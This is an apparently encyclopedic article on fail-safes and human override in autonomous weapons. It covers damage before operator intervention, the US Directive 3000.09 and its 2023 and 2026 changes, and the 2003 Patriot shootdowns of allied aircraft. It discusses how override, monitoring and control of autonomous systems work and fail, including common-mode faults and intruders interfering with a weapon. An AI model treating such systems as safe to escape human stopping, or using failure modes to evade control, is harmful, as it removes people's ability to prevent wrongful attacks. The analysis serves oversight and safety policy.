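# Fail-safes and human override in autonomous weapons

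## What a fail-safe is and how much damage can precede it

An autonomous weapon can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator once someone has switched it on. Paul Scharre (2016) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that at least 30 countries have air, rocket or missile defences with such a mode. In this mode, the weapon fires without waiting for approval, while people watch and can step in. Militaries want these weapons where attacks arrive too fast for people to respond, or where radio contact with the weapon is likely to fail.

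A weapon that goes wrong can destroy the wrong things, and that damage can't be undone. American officials call this an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on people or things that neither the weapon's commander nor its operator meant to hit, or one that causes unacceptable collateral damage. The usual remedy is an override, an operator's action that stops or changes what the weapon is doing. But operators need time to see that something is wrong, and the weapon may keep firing in the meantime.

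### Who picks the target, and who can stop the attack

The most widely used definitions come from the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon), also called the Department of War since 2025. In January 2023 it replaced its 2012 directive on the subject with the current one, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). States had no agreed definition, according to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, and the international debate used the American wording. Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and found the core definition almost unchanged. The new text drops the word "human" before "operator", though it still defines an operator as a person. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, and asks for an update.

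The directive defines an operator-supervised autonomous weapon as one that chooses its own targets, like any autonomous weapon, but is designed to let operators intervene and end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be one particular formation of enemy tanks, but not any tank of a given model.

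Engineers and diplomats often describe the same distinctions in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the machine performs a task, then waits for approval before continuing. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the human stops it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can supervise the machine and intervene while it works. These arrangements correspond roughly to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and unsupervised autonomous weapons.

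The correspondence is only rough because choosing a target and stopping an attack are different powers. The Pentagon classes "fire and forget" homing missiles as semi-autonomous because a person chooses the target, but that person may be unable to call the missile back after launch. Of the Pentagon's categories, only operator-supervised weapons are defined by a human operator's ability to stop an attack.

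### Safe states and four ways to fail

A fail-safe is a design feature that brings a system to a harmless condition, its safe state, when something goes wrong. It can work without any human, as when an overheating nuclear reactor drops control rods into its core to stop the chain reaction. In computerised machines, a fail-safe can be a run-time monitor, a separate, simpler system that watches the main one during operation and stops or replaces it when a limit is near. Scharre also counts the human operator as a fail-safe. It is clearer to call what the operator does an override and keep "fail-safe" for what the designers built in, since the two can fail separately.

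Some machines have an obvious safe state; a lift, for example, can stop. An airliner cannot stop in mid-air, so pilots who take over from a failed autopilot may have to fly it for a while before anyone on board is safe. For a weapon, the natural candidate for a safe state is ceasing fire. This is right if the target is a friendly aircraft, but if the target is a real missile closing on a ship, ceasing fire leaves the crew in danger.

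Scharre distinguishes three designs for an uncrewed vehicle that has lost communication with its controllers. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people had already authorised and defends itself by non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited lethal force in self-defence, and a "fail-deadly" one may attack new targets that nobody has approved. He grants that a fail-deadly design may sometimes carry less risk for friendly forces overall. So the safe state of a weapon depends on its situation and on whose safety the designer had in mind, and somebody has to settle both before the fault occurs.

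Fail-safes matter because robustness, the ability to keep working as intended under faults, unfamiliar conditions and enemy interference, has limits. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (Dean, Gilbert and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes robustness, which concerns how likely a system is to fail, from resiliency, which concerns whether it can fail safely. For example, a gun that misidentifies an aircraft once in a million encounters, but that nobody can switch off when it does, is robust but not resilient.

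An older scheme makes finer distinctions. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, drew up *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*, partly to guide applicants for its grants. The survey groups the ways an AI system can fail to do what its makers intended into four categories. A weapon instructed to attack any radar that emits a certain kind of signal can serve as an example.

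- Verification means showing that a system meets its written requirements ("Did I build the system right?"). Here the makers would have to show that the weapon attacks radars with that signal and nothing else.
- Validity, which engineers more often call validation, asks whether a system that meets its requirements does what its makers want in real use ("Did I build the right system?"). If an ally has bought the same model of radar, the weapon can follow its instructions perfectly and still destroy an ally's equipment.
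- Security means keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- Control covers what is left once the others have failed: "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

The survey explains why work under the first heading cannot replace work under the second. A proof about a system always has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions *A*, then the behaviour satisfies requirements *R*". The system can still fail its owner if *A* is false in the real world, or if *R* is a bad description of what the owner wanted. The survey's example of a bad *R*, taken from a standard textbook, is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. No proof can rule this out, because nobody has a formal statement of "desirable" to check the requirement against. Weapons are also especially exposed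 to false assumptions, because their makers have to write down assumptions about a battlefield, and the enemy has every reason to make them false.

In its section on control, the survey said that for some safety-critical systems, "especially vehicles and weapons platforms", it may be desirable to keep some form of meaningful human control, whether in the loop, on the loop or by some other protocol. It added that this would take technical work, and elsewhere it listed the definition of "meaningful" as an open question. The survey is now a historical document, and it offered little more on this point.

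### The damage before anyone intervenes

Scharre's report of the following year is more useful here because it covers how much human control can help once a machine is already failing. Scharre had led the working group that drafted the Pentagon's 2012 directive, according to the introduction to his *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023). He says people control an autonomous system either by predicting what it will do and using it only where it will do the right thing, or by correcting it when it does the wrong thing. Once prediction has failed, they can only correct it, and the risk depends on what he calls damage potential, the amount of damage the system could do before a human operator could take corrective action. For a weapon, this varies with its armament, its speed of engagement, the ammunition it carries, its geographic reach and the delay before correction.

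A simple formula captures the central part of the idea. Suppose a faulty weapon makes wrongful attacks at a steady rate *r*. Let *T* be the intervention time, from the first wrongful act to its end, and let *M* be the number of attacks for which the weapon has ammunition. In time *T* the weapon makes *r* × *T* wrongful attacks, unless it runs out first. The damage before intervention, counted in wrongful attacks, is therefore

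*D* = min(*M*, *r* × *T*).

*T* has four parts: noticing the fault, deciding what to do, sending the command, and the weapon's own delay in stopping. A better switch shortens only the last two. Noticing the fault can take far longer than the other three combined. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which Scharre recounts, the automatic safeties and the operators reacted within 13 seconds. The operators had the controls they needed but did not know which one to use. They took eight minutes to discover that a valve in the emergency cooling system was closed, because a repair tag hid its indicator light, and two hours and twenty minutes to discover that another valve was stuck open.

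In a hypothetical case, an automatic gun that fires 10 rounds a second begins to fire at a friendly aircraft. Its operator takes 2 seconds to notice, 1 second to decide and half a second to press the button and have the gun stop, so *T* is 3.5 seconds and the gun fires 35 rounds. If the magazine holds 1,000 rounds, the override keeps the other 965 from being fired, but whether it succeeds depends on where the 35 went. At this rate the magazine is empty after 100 seconds, so an operator who takes longer than that prevents no rounds from being fired, and *M* alone sets the limit.

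Suppose a drone with a single warhead commits to the wrong target 8 seconds before impact. Here *M* is 1 and *D* can only be 0 or 1. An operator who completes an override in 6 seconds prevents all of the harm, and one who takes 10 seconds prevents none. The intervention time for such a weapon has to start at the wrong choice of target, because the explosion comes too late to serve as a warning.

The formula counts attacks without weighing the harm each one does, so a stun gun and a 2,000-pound bomb score the same. It also omits the likelihood of an error, which can differ greatly between weapons with the same *M*. Scharre compares two real weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely target. The Harpy, a loitering munition that searches a wide area on its own, can stay up for more than two and a half hours. Each can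 hit at most one wrong object, so *M* is 1 for both, but the Harpy has far more time and space in which to come across one. A full account of risk needs the probability of error as well as *D*.

Requiring human approval before each attack also limits the damage. The weapon stops after every engagement, so an error affects only one engagement before a person checks again, however fast the weapon can fire. This protection depends on how carefully the person checks. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can reduce approval to a formality, so that a nominally semi-autonomous weapon operates almost autonomously.

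### One fault in many weapons

A software fault can affect many weapons at once. If an army fields a hundred drones that run the same software, every drone has the same mistakes in its code, and the same circumstances may trigger them in all hundred. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault appears in many units, or in a system and its safeguard, at the same time.

Suppose, again hypothetically, that each of those hundred drones makes a wrongful attack every 10 minutes. The fleet then makes 10 wrongful attacks a minute, even though a single drone looks manageable because its operator has 10 minutes between attacks. If the staff need 30 minutes to establish that the drones share a fault and to ground them all, the fleet will make 300 wrongful attacks, provided that each drone carries at least three munitions. With two munitions each, the drones would run out after 200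 attacks. A standing order to ground the whole fleet within 5 minutes of the first wrongful strike would reduce the total to 50. But every false alarm would then take a hundred drones out of the fight, which makes the order hard to give in the middle of a battle.

According to Scharre, the main difference between machines and soldiers is that many machines can make the same mistake at once. People make mistakes in war all the time, but it is extremely unlikely that thousands of them will make the same one in the same way at the same time. This slightly overstates the contrast, since soldiers share training and orders, and a false report that reaches every unit can mislead many of them together. Still, each soldier can doubt the report independently, whereas identical programs given identical inputs will all respond in the same way.

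Safeguards can have the same problem. Dean and colleagues observe that to certify a system as safe, engineers need both individual and simultaneous failures of its parts to be improbable. If a weapon and its cut-off each fail independently once in a thousand uses, both fail together once in a million. If one cause can disable both, they may fail together as often as once in a thousand uses. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power and also caused the tsunami that flooded the backups, and 12 of the 13 emergency generators failed. In a weapon, a single fault or intrusion could similarly cause wrongful attacks and block the command to stop. *T* then has no upper limit and *D* equals *M*. Scharre therefore emphasizes physical access. If control of the software is lost, a crew standing next to a gun can still disable it by hand, but a controller who can reach it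 only through software cannot stop it.

An override therefore limits harm only when *T* is short compared with the pace of the damage. If *U* is the largest number of wrongful attacks that a commander could accept, the override must work within *U* / *r*. A limit of 10 stray rounds leaves one second for the gun, and a limit of 10 wrongful attacks leaves one minute for the fleet of drones, even though no single drone is fast. If even one wrongful attack is too many, an override that begins with the first explosion is too late, however fast it works. Protection then has to come from the choice of where and when to switch the weapon on, or from a fail-safe that acts before the weapon fires.

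## The US directive on autonomy in weapon systems

When nobody can count on stopping a weapon in time, safety depends on earlier decisions about how to design it and where to activate it. In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs those decisions. Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued the original in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the current version dates from January 2023. It covers armed systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, whether or not their force is lethal and whether or not they use AI. A Pentagon official quoted by Garamone (2023) in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* said that not all autonomous weapons will use AI. The directive doesn't cover mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities. It also doesn't cover weapons that belong to other agencies, such as the Central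 Intelligence Agency, as Human Rights Watch points out.

Much of the directive assigns duties to offices, but its core is a short list of properties that a weapon must have. An engineer could read that list as a specification without numbers.

### What the weapon must be able to do

Under the directive, designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this wording. Scharre, who went through the new text clause by clause, thinks changing it would have been very significant, because American diplomats had based their position at the United Nations on the phrase.

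The directive does not define "appropriate", and a person can exercise the judgment it requires long before a weapon fires. Under the 2023 text, officials reviewing a new weapon check for human judgment in its "envisioned planning and employment processes", so judgment during planning counts. A commander may well meet the requirement without ever seeing a target, for example by studying an area, concluding that it holds only enemy radars and sending a radar-hunting munition there for 20 minutes. Human Rights Watch objects that neither version makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

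A weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further operator input before continuing. The 2012 directive limited only the time. Scharre concludes from the added limit on area that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

This requirement is the closest the directive comes to a fail-safe, because it can work without anyone noticing a fault. The weapon has to track the time and its own position, compare both with its limits, and stop or request operator input if it cannot stay within them. If it has lost contact with the operator, it can only stop. If jamming has corrupted its position estimate, it may not detect that it has left the permitted area.

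A time limit also puts a ceiling on the damage before intervention. If *L* is the longest time the weapon may operate, then wrongful attacks cannot exceed

min(*M*, *r* × *L*),

even if no operator ever steps in. Take the hypothetical fleet of a hundred drones with a shared fault, each making a wrongful attack every 10 minutes. A 20-minute limit holds the fleet to 200 wrongful attacks, whereas staff who needed half an hour to ground it would have allowed 300. For a gun that fires 10 rounds a second, the same limit is useless, since the magazine of 1,000 rounds is empty after 100 seconds. And no limit of this kind protects a friendly radar that happens to stand inside the permitted area.

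The 2012 criteria for reviewers required a design that minimised "the probability or consequences" of failures, and in 2023 the "or" became "and". Under the old criteria, a manufacturer could have offered a very low error rate instead of a way to limit the damage from an error, but the new ones require both.

The interface rules bear most directly on override. Controls must be readily understandable to trained operators, and the system must provide transparent feedback on its status and clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. The 2023 directive adds, as an example, that the interface should show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. These rules correspond to the human parts of the intervention time. Status feedback helps operators notice a fault, a clear division of tasks helps them decide what to do, and a deactivation procedure helps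 them send the command faster. But the directive sets no maximum for any of these parts or for their total. It also doesn't require the deactivation procedure to work after launch, so a missile would arguably comply if its crew could switch off its seeker on the ground but had no way to call it back in flight.

The 2023 version of the directive incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. One of them, "Governable", requires the Pentagon to be able "to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". This is the closest the directive comes to a general duty to provide an override. But the principle applies only to AI capabilities, so older autonomous weapons that follow hand-written rules may not be covered. It also sets no deadline, so grounding a type of drone the day after one hit the wrong convoy would count as deactivating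 a deployed system.

### Supervision as an exemption

The directive does not, then, require that an operator be able to stop every autonomous weapon during an attack. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes operator-supervised ones but "is not limited to" them. The Pentagon can approve a weapon that nobody can stop after launch, provided that senior officials agree. Operator supervision matters mainly because it can release a weapon from their scrutiny. The 2023 directive exempts four groups from senior review:

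- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous weapons;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and that select only materiel targets;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel targets;
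- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic attack.

Materiel means equipment rather than people, but people may be inside it. Scharre's examples of permitted targets include aircraft and vehicles as well as rockets and missiles. A supervised defensive weapon that mistakes a crewed aircraft for an incoming threat therefore still falls within the exempt category.

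There is a good case for the exemption. A ship under attack by many missiles at once may have no time for a person to approve each shot, the targets are mostly machines, and the crew has a strong reason to watch the weapon closely. Even Human Rights Watch, which wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, accepts that such an exception may be legitimate. The case was stronger under the 2012 text, which, as Scharre reads it, required a supervised weapon to be in the same place as the people it protected, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text drops this condition. A base can now rely on a networked weapon somewhere else, and the Pentagon can put a supervised weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Scharre also observes that the clause on uncrewed vehicles omits the limit to time-critical or saturation attacks.

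The change weakens the safeguard the exemption depends on. When nobody is beside the weapon, a network failure can make it impossible to override. The weapon still counts as operator-supervised, because the definition is based on what the weapon was designed to allow.

The 2023 text also dropped an explicit safeguard from the clause on semi-autonomous weapons. The 2012 text required that such a weapon on an uncrewed platform be designed so that, if communications failed, it would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. A drone designed to pick its own targets once the link drops would probably still need senior review, because it would have an intended autonomous mode.

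### Senior review and the waiver

Weapons outside the four groups need approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins roughly when engineers have a reviewed preliminary design. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. For the fielding approval, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

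At the first stage, the officials check that the design leaves room for human judgment, stays within its limits of time and area, and minimises the probability and consequences of failures. They also check that the design and its intended use account for risks to "non-targets". Scharre calls this new criterion an important addition, since much of the worry about autonomous weapons is that they will attack something other than their intended target. Test plans and a preliminary legal review must also be in place.

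At the second stage, the officials must confirm that the makers have tested the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that trained operators have an interface they can understand. Somebody must also be watching for changes in the weapon's surroundings, inputs or use that could cause failures later. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Reprogramming is a slow form of override that cannot stop an attack already under way, but it can keep a software fault shared across a fleet from causing the same accident again.

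A weapon has to go through both stages of approval again if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures come to differ substantially from what the officials approved. The directive does not say how large a difference is substantial, which makes it unclear when software that developers update every few weeks needs new approval.

There is almost no public evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. That year the Congressional Research Service also knew of no weapon that had undergone review, because the United States was not known to be developing lethal autonomous weapons. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. The record fits two explanations equally well: the process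 was so strict that it discouraged developers from applying, or hardly anyone needed it because the exemptions covered what the military wanted.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 text required the request to come from two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The 2023 text changes the "and" to "or", which, as Scharre notes, in theory lets any one of them ask alone. He describes the waiver clause as an escape from the whole approval process. The 2012 text also barred the deputy secretary from waiving the legal review, but the 2023 text does not.

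The waiver covers only the senior review and its criteria. The weapon must still undergo legal review by the armed services and meet the rules on testing, limits of time and area, and the operator's interface, which are in a different part of the directive. However, the waiver removes the check by officials from outside the programme that the weapon meets these requirements, at a time when the programme's own staff are under the greatest pressure to deliver.

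The directive sets no time limit on a waiver. Legislative text in ETO AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, would require the secretary of defense to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the expected duration. Congress could then count the waivers, though the notice could arrive after the weapon had been used.

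### Failure and its acceptable level

The directive defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The causes it lists include human error, coding errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations. An enemy who tricks a weapon into firing at the wrong vehicle has therefore caused a failure, even if every component worked as designed.

In 2023 the Pentagon added a sentence to the directive defining what it means to minimise failures. Designers must reduce the likelihood and harm of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while ensuring that the weapon can still accomplish its mission. They need not reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Scharre interprets this to mean that the Pentagon does not expect zero failures.

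A directive on autonomous weapons has to accept some risk of error, because a defensive gun that never fires will never hit a friendly aircraft but will also let every missile through. But "acceptable" has no meaning until someone attaches a number and a unit to it. Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements. A unit that uses it 50 times has about a 5% chance of at least one wrongful attack, which a commander might accept. An army that uses it 5,000 times should expect five. The error rate is the same in both cases, so whether it is acceptable depends on whether the limit applies per engagement, per mission or per war.

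Several people help set the level. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees the establishment of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects to help answer how safe a weapon must be to win approval. The senior reviewers then decide whether the testing was thorough enough, given the harm an unintended engagement could do. Commanders in the field also influence the level, because collateral damage counts as an unintended engagement only when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Of these standards, only the law of war comes from outside the American chain of command. The directive contains no threshold that an outsider could compare with a weapon's record.

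The question matters more for exempt weapons because the definition of operator supervision depends on how much damage is acceptable. If a gun fires 35 rounds before its operator can stop it, whether it meets that definition determines whether senior officials review it. Human Rights Watch asked who is responsible for determining when a weapon needs review, but the directive does not name that person. It calls for a written record of each decision that a weapon is exempt, and a working group created in 2023 can advise if a service asks.

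### Two readings of the 2023 wording

Scharre and Human Rights Watch both compared the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive, and they agree on more than their conclusions suggest. The 2012 version required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence". Scharre calls this a softer requirement, and Human Rights Watch calls it weaker and counts six uses of the new phrase. The new phrase describes more accurately what tests can achieve, because no finite set of trials can guarantee how a weapon will perform on a battlefield. But it has the same weakness as "acceptable levels", because engineers can state confidence as a figure and the Pentagon has not published one.

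According to Scharre, the revision leaves the essentials of the policy unchanged, makes its procedures clearer, and adds requirements to monitor weapons after fielding and to repeat the review when they change. Human Rights Watch welcomes the geographic limit but considers the directive inadequate because it prohibits no autonomous weapon outright and still allows weapons that target people, with approval or a waiver.

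Human Rights Watch's objection to the new definition of an unintended engagement is less convincing. The old definition covered force "resulting in damage to" persons or objects that operators did not intend to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. The group fears that the new wording excludes harm to civilian infrastructure near a legitimate target. A Pentagon official replied that the change was meant to broaden the definition. Both versions also include unacceptable levels of collateral damage, so such harm still counts if it is severe enough.

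Human Rights Watch has a stronger case about the word "control". The 2012 text referred repeatedly to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", while the 2023 text refers to unauthorised parties "interfering with" its operation. The official said the change was made for technical accuracy and that "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". The new text still covers the danger of an intruder, but Human Rights Watch argues that control includes both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A commander can exercise judgment over a weapon before launch and have no means of stopping it afterwards, so a rule written entirely in terms of judgment does not cover the ability to stop it.

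### The changes of 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures by which the American armed forces decide what to attack. The Pentagon did not publish the document, but Bloomberg News reviewed it for a report that NDTV carried in June. According to the report, a new chapter on the future says that in current practice "a human initiates actions" and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The document also warns against over-reliance on AI output without human oversight and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

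The first of these phrases describes a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The human's job would shift from approving attacks to stopping them. Where a pause for approval limits harm today, the limit would then depend on how quickly a human could intervene. A Pentagon official responded that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. Taken literally, this fits poorly with a directive that has exempted supervised autonomous weapons since 2012, unless the official meant to leave out older, rule-based automation such as the automatic modes of ship defences. The doctrine does not change the approval rules, so a weapon of the kind it foresees would still have to satisfy Directive 3000.09.

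President Donald Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security on 5 June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the secretary to issue an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. Previously, the Pentagon only had to update or cancel such a directive within 10 years. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* described the "relatively obscure" directive as the centre of an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate guardrails.

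No new version appears to have become public by 2 December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine, but the January 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Under the memorandum, an update would have to be consistent with both a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and a requirement that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". This definition is closer to an override than the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", because it requires both noticing a problem and correcting it. It does not specify how much damage may occur before the correction. The memorandum neither repeats the phrase about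 human judgment nor instructs the Pentagon to drop it.

It requires the government to make sure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. This concern arose from a dispute with the AI company Anthropic. In January, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and Anthropic then refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association. A practical argument for the rule is that a cut-off controlled by a supplier could leave troops without the system in battle or give an intruder a way into it. The rule also means that a supplier who discovers a dangerous fault in its own model has to persuade the Pentagon to stop using it.

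In September Hegseth announced a proposed Autonomous Warfare Command, which could affect who applies the directive. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported that the command, under a four-star officer, would build and supply autonomous systems for all the services. Planners intend to consult Congress by the end of December about giving the command acquisition powers like those of a military service, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. If Congress does not legislate, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The target date for initial operation is 1 October 2027.

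The planners' memo, as Vincent reports it, does not change the senior review, but the command would fit awkwardly into the existing rules. Under the directive, the services, the defence agencies and the special operations command design and test weapons and submit them for review, while the other combatant commands use weapons within the terms of their approval. A command that did both would need to be added to the first group, because otherwise nobody would have a clear duty to submit its weapons.

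Changes to the ordinary approval process may matter sooner. In autumn 2026 the Pentagon issued a memo on counter-drone weapons, and Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). According to the Pentagon's release, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must treat delay as an operational risk, complete legal reviews generally within 10 days, and give written reasons for any refusal. The release mentions no matching duty to give reasons for an approval. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a material change creates a new risk. Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which focuses on countering drones, will coordinate these reviews with a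 manager for unmanned systems. Hegseth had created that post by the summer (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*).

Avoiding duplicate reviews is sensible where the conditions are the same. A gun tested at a desert base and then installed near a civilian airport faces different aircraft, and someone has to recognise this as a material change. The memo does not change the rules for operational use, and the release does not mention Directive 3000.09. But an autonomous weapon that defends a base against drones under an operator's supervision is already exempt from senior review. It needs only the ordinary approvals, which officials now have to speed up.

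## Patriot missiles in 2003 and the USS Vincennes in 1988

The exemption for supervised defensive weapons assumes that people who watch a weapon closely will stop it when it makes a mistake. American crews supervised the Patriot air and missile defence system during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire interceptor missiles at the hostile ones. In *Patriot Wars*, John Hawley (2017) describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement, which makes it an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. In either mode, an operator can abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the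 US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot and similar systems for more than 35 years.

### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the screen showed one coming directly at the battery. The system sent an electronic identification query and got no reply. The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The summary does not name the firing mode, but it treats the launch as the crew's decision.

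The Patriot crew could have prevented the attack on the Tornado by waiting. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But waiting could have killed the crew if the computer's first classification had been right, and the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had not focused on recognising false alarms.

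The symbol was wrong because the classification rules were too broad. They were based on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending to land without an identification signal matched them. The inquiry said the rules should have been much tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. This looks like a failure of validation, since the rules did not suit the airspace over Kuwait.

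Identification depended on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded signal from the ground. The battery could send the encrypted signal, known as Mode 4, but the Tornado's IFF equipment did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery also lacked the codes for Mode 1, a simpler signal that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although equipment without power might not have answered Mode 1 either.

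IFF gives clear information only when an aircraft replies. Silence can come from an enemy or from a friendly aircraft with broken equipment, but Patriot's rules counted it as one sign of a hostile missile. This was the opposite of a fail-safe, because a fault on the friendly aircraft made an attack more likely.

Other sensors might have resolved the doubt, but the battery had almost no access to them. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, a term that refers to the lack of a full connection to headquarters and not to who selects targets. With a better picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

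The American investigation put more weight on the aircraft. According to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed IFF equipment and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British inquiry also found that the crew had followed their rules. Disciplining them would therefore have changed little, because another crew following the same rules could have done the same thing.

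### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, Hawley explains, commanders tried to add a pause before firing by having crews keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

On 2 April the screens showed an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired once the launchers were ready. Its missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush.

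*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes what the crew saw. Riggs was a television reporter who had travelled with the battery, but he relied on unnamed sources for the shoot-down itself. The symbol on their screen looked more credible than any false track the crew had seen before. The computer gave a launch point in Iraq and predicted an impact on the battery's own position. An operator could have opened another display to check whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. No published account gives an exact time for the decision; Riggs writes only of seconds.

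The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to Central Command's summary, operators at two batteries and the command centre all mistook the jet for a missile, and the command centre ordered the launch. In Hawley's account, the command centre gave no such order, and the track came from electromagnetic interference, not the jet. The interceptor has its own seeker for the last part of its flight, and this seeker detected the F/A-18 while searching for a missile.

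The difference affects what an override could have achieved. If Patriot had misclassified a real jet, checking its speed should have exposed the error. A false track might have shown a believable missile speed, in which case only information from outside Patriot would have helped. The dispute may be impossible to settle, since Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

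In both versions, the screens misled people in more than one place. Central Command, as quoted in The Washington Post, found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident". They took the second battery's report as independent confirmation, but both batteries used the same kind of radar and software. If the same interference or classification rule misled both, their agreement was a common-mode failure and added almost no evidence.

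The crew could still have aborted the interceptors in flight. An Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not doing so, because it believed there was enough evidence at the time to justify an abort. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. An abort also requires someone to doubt the target within seconds of the launch. According to Riggs, the crew celebrated when they saw on the radar that their target had been destroyed.

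### Why trusting the system was a bad bet

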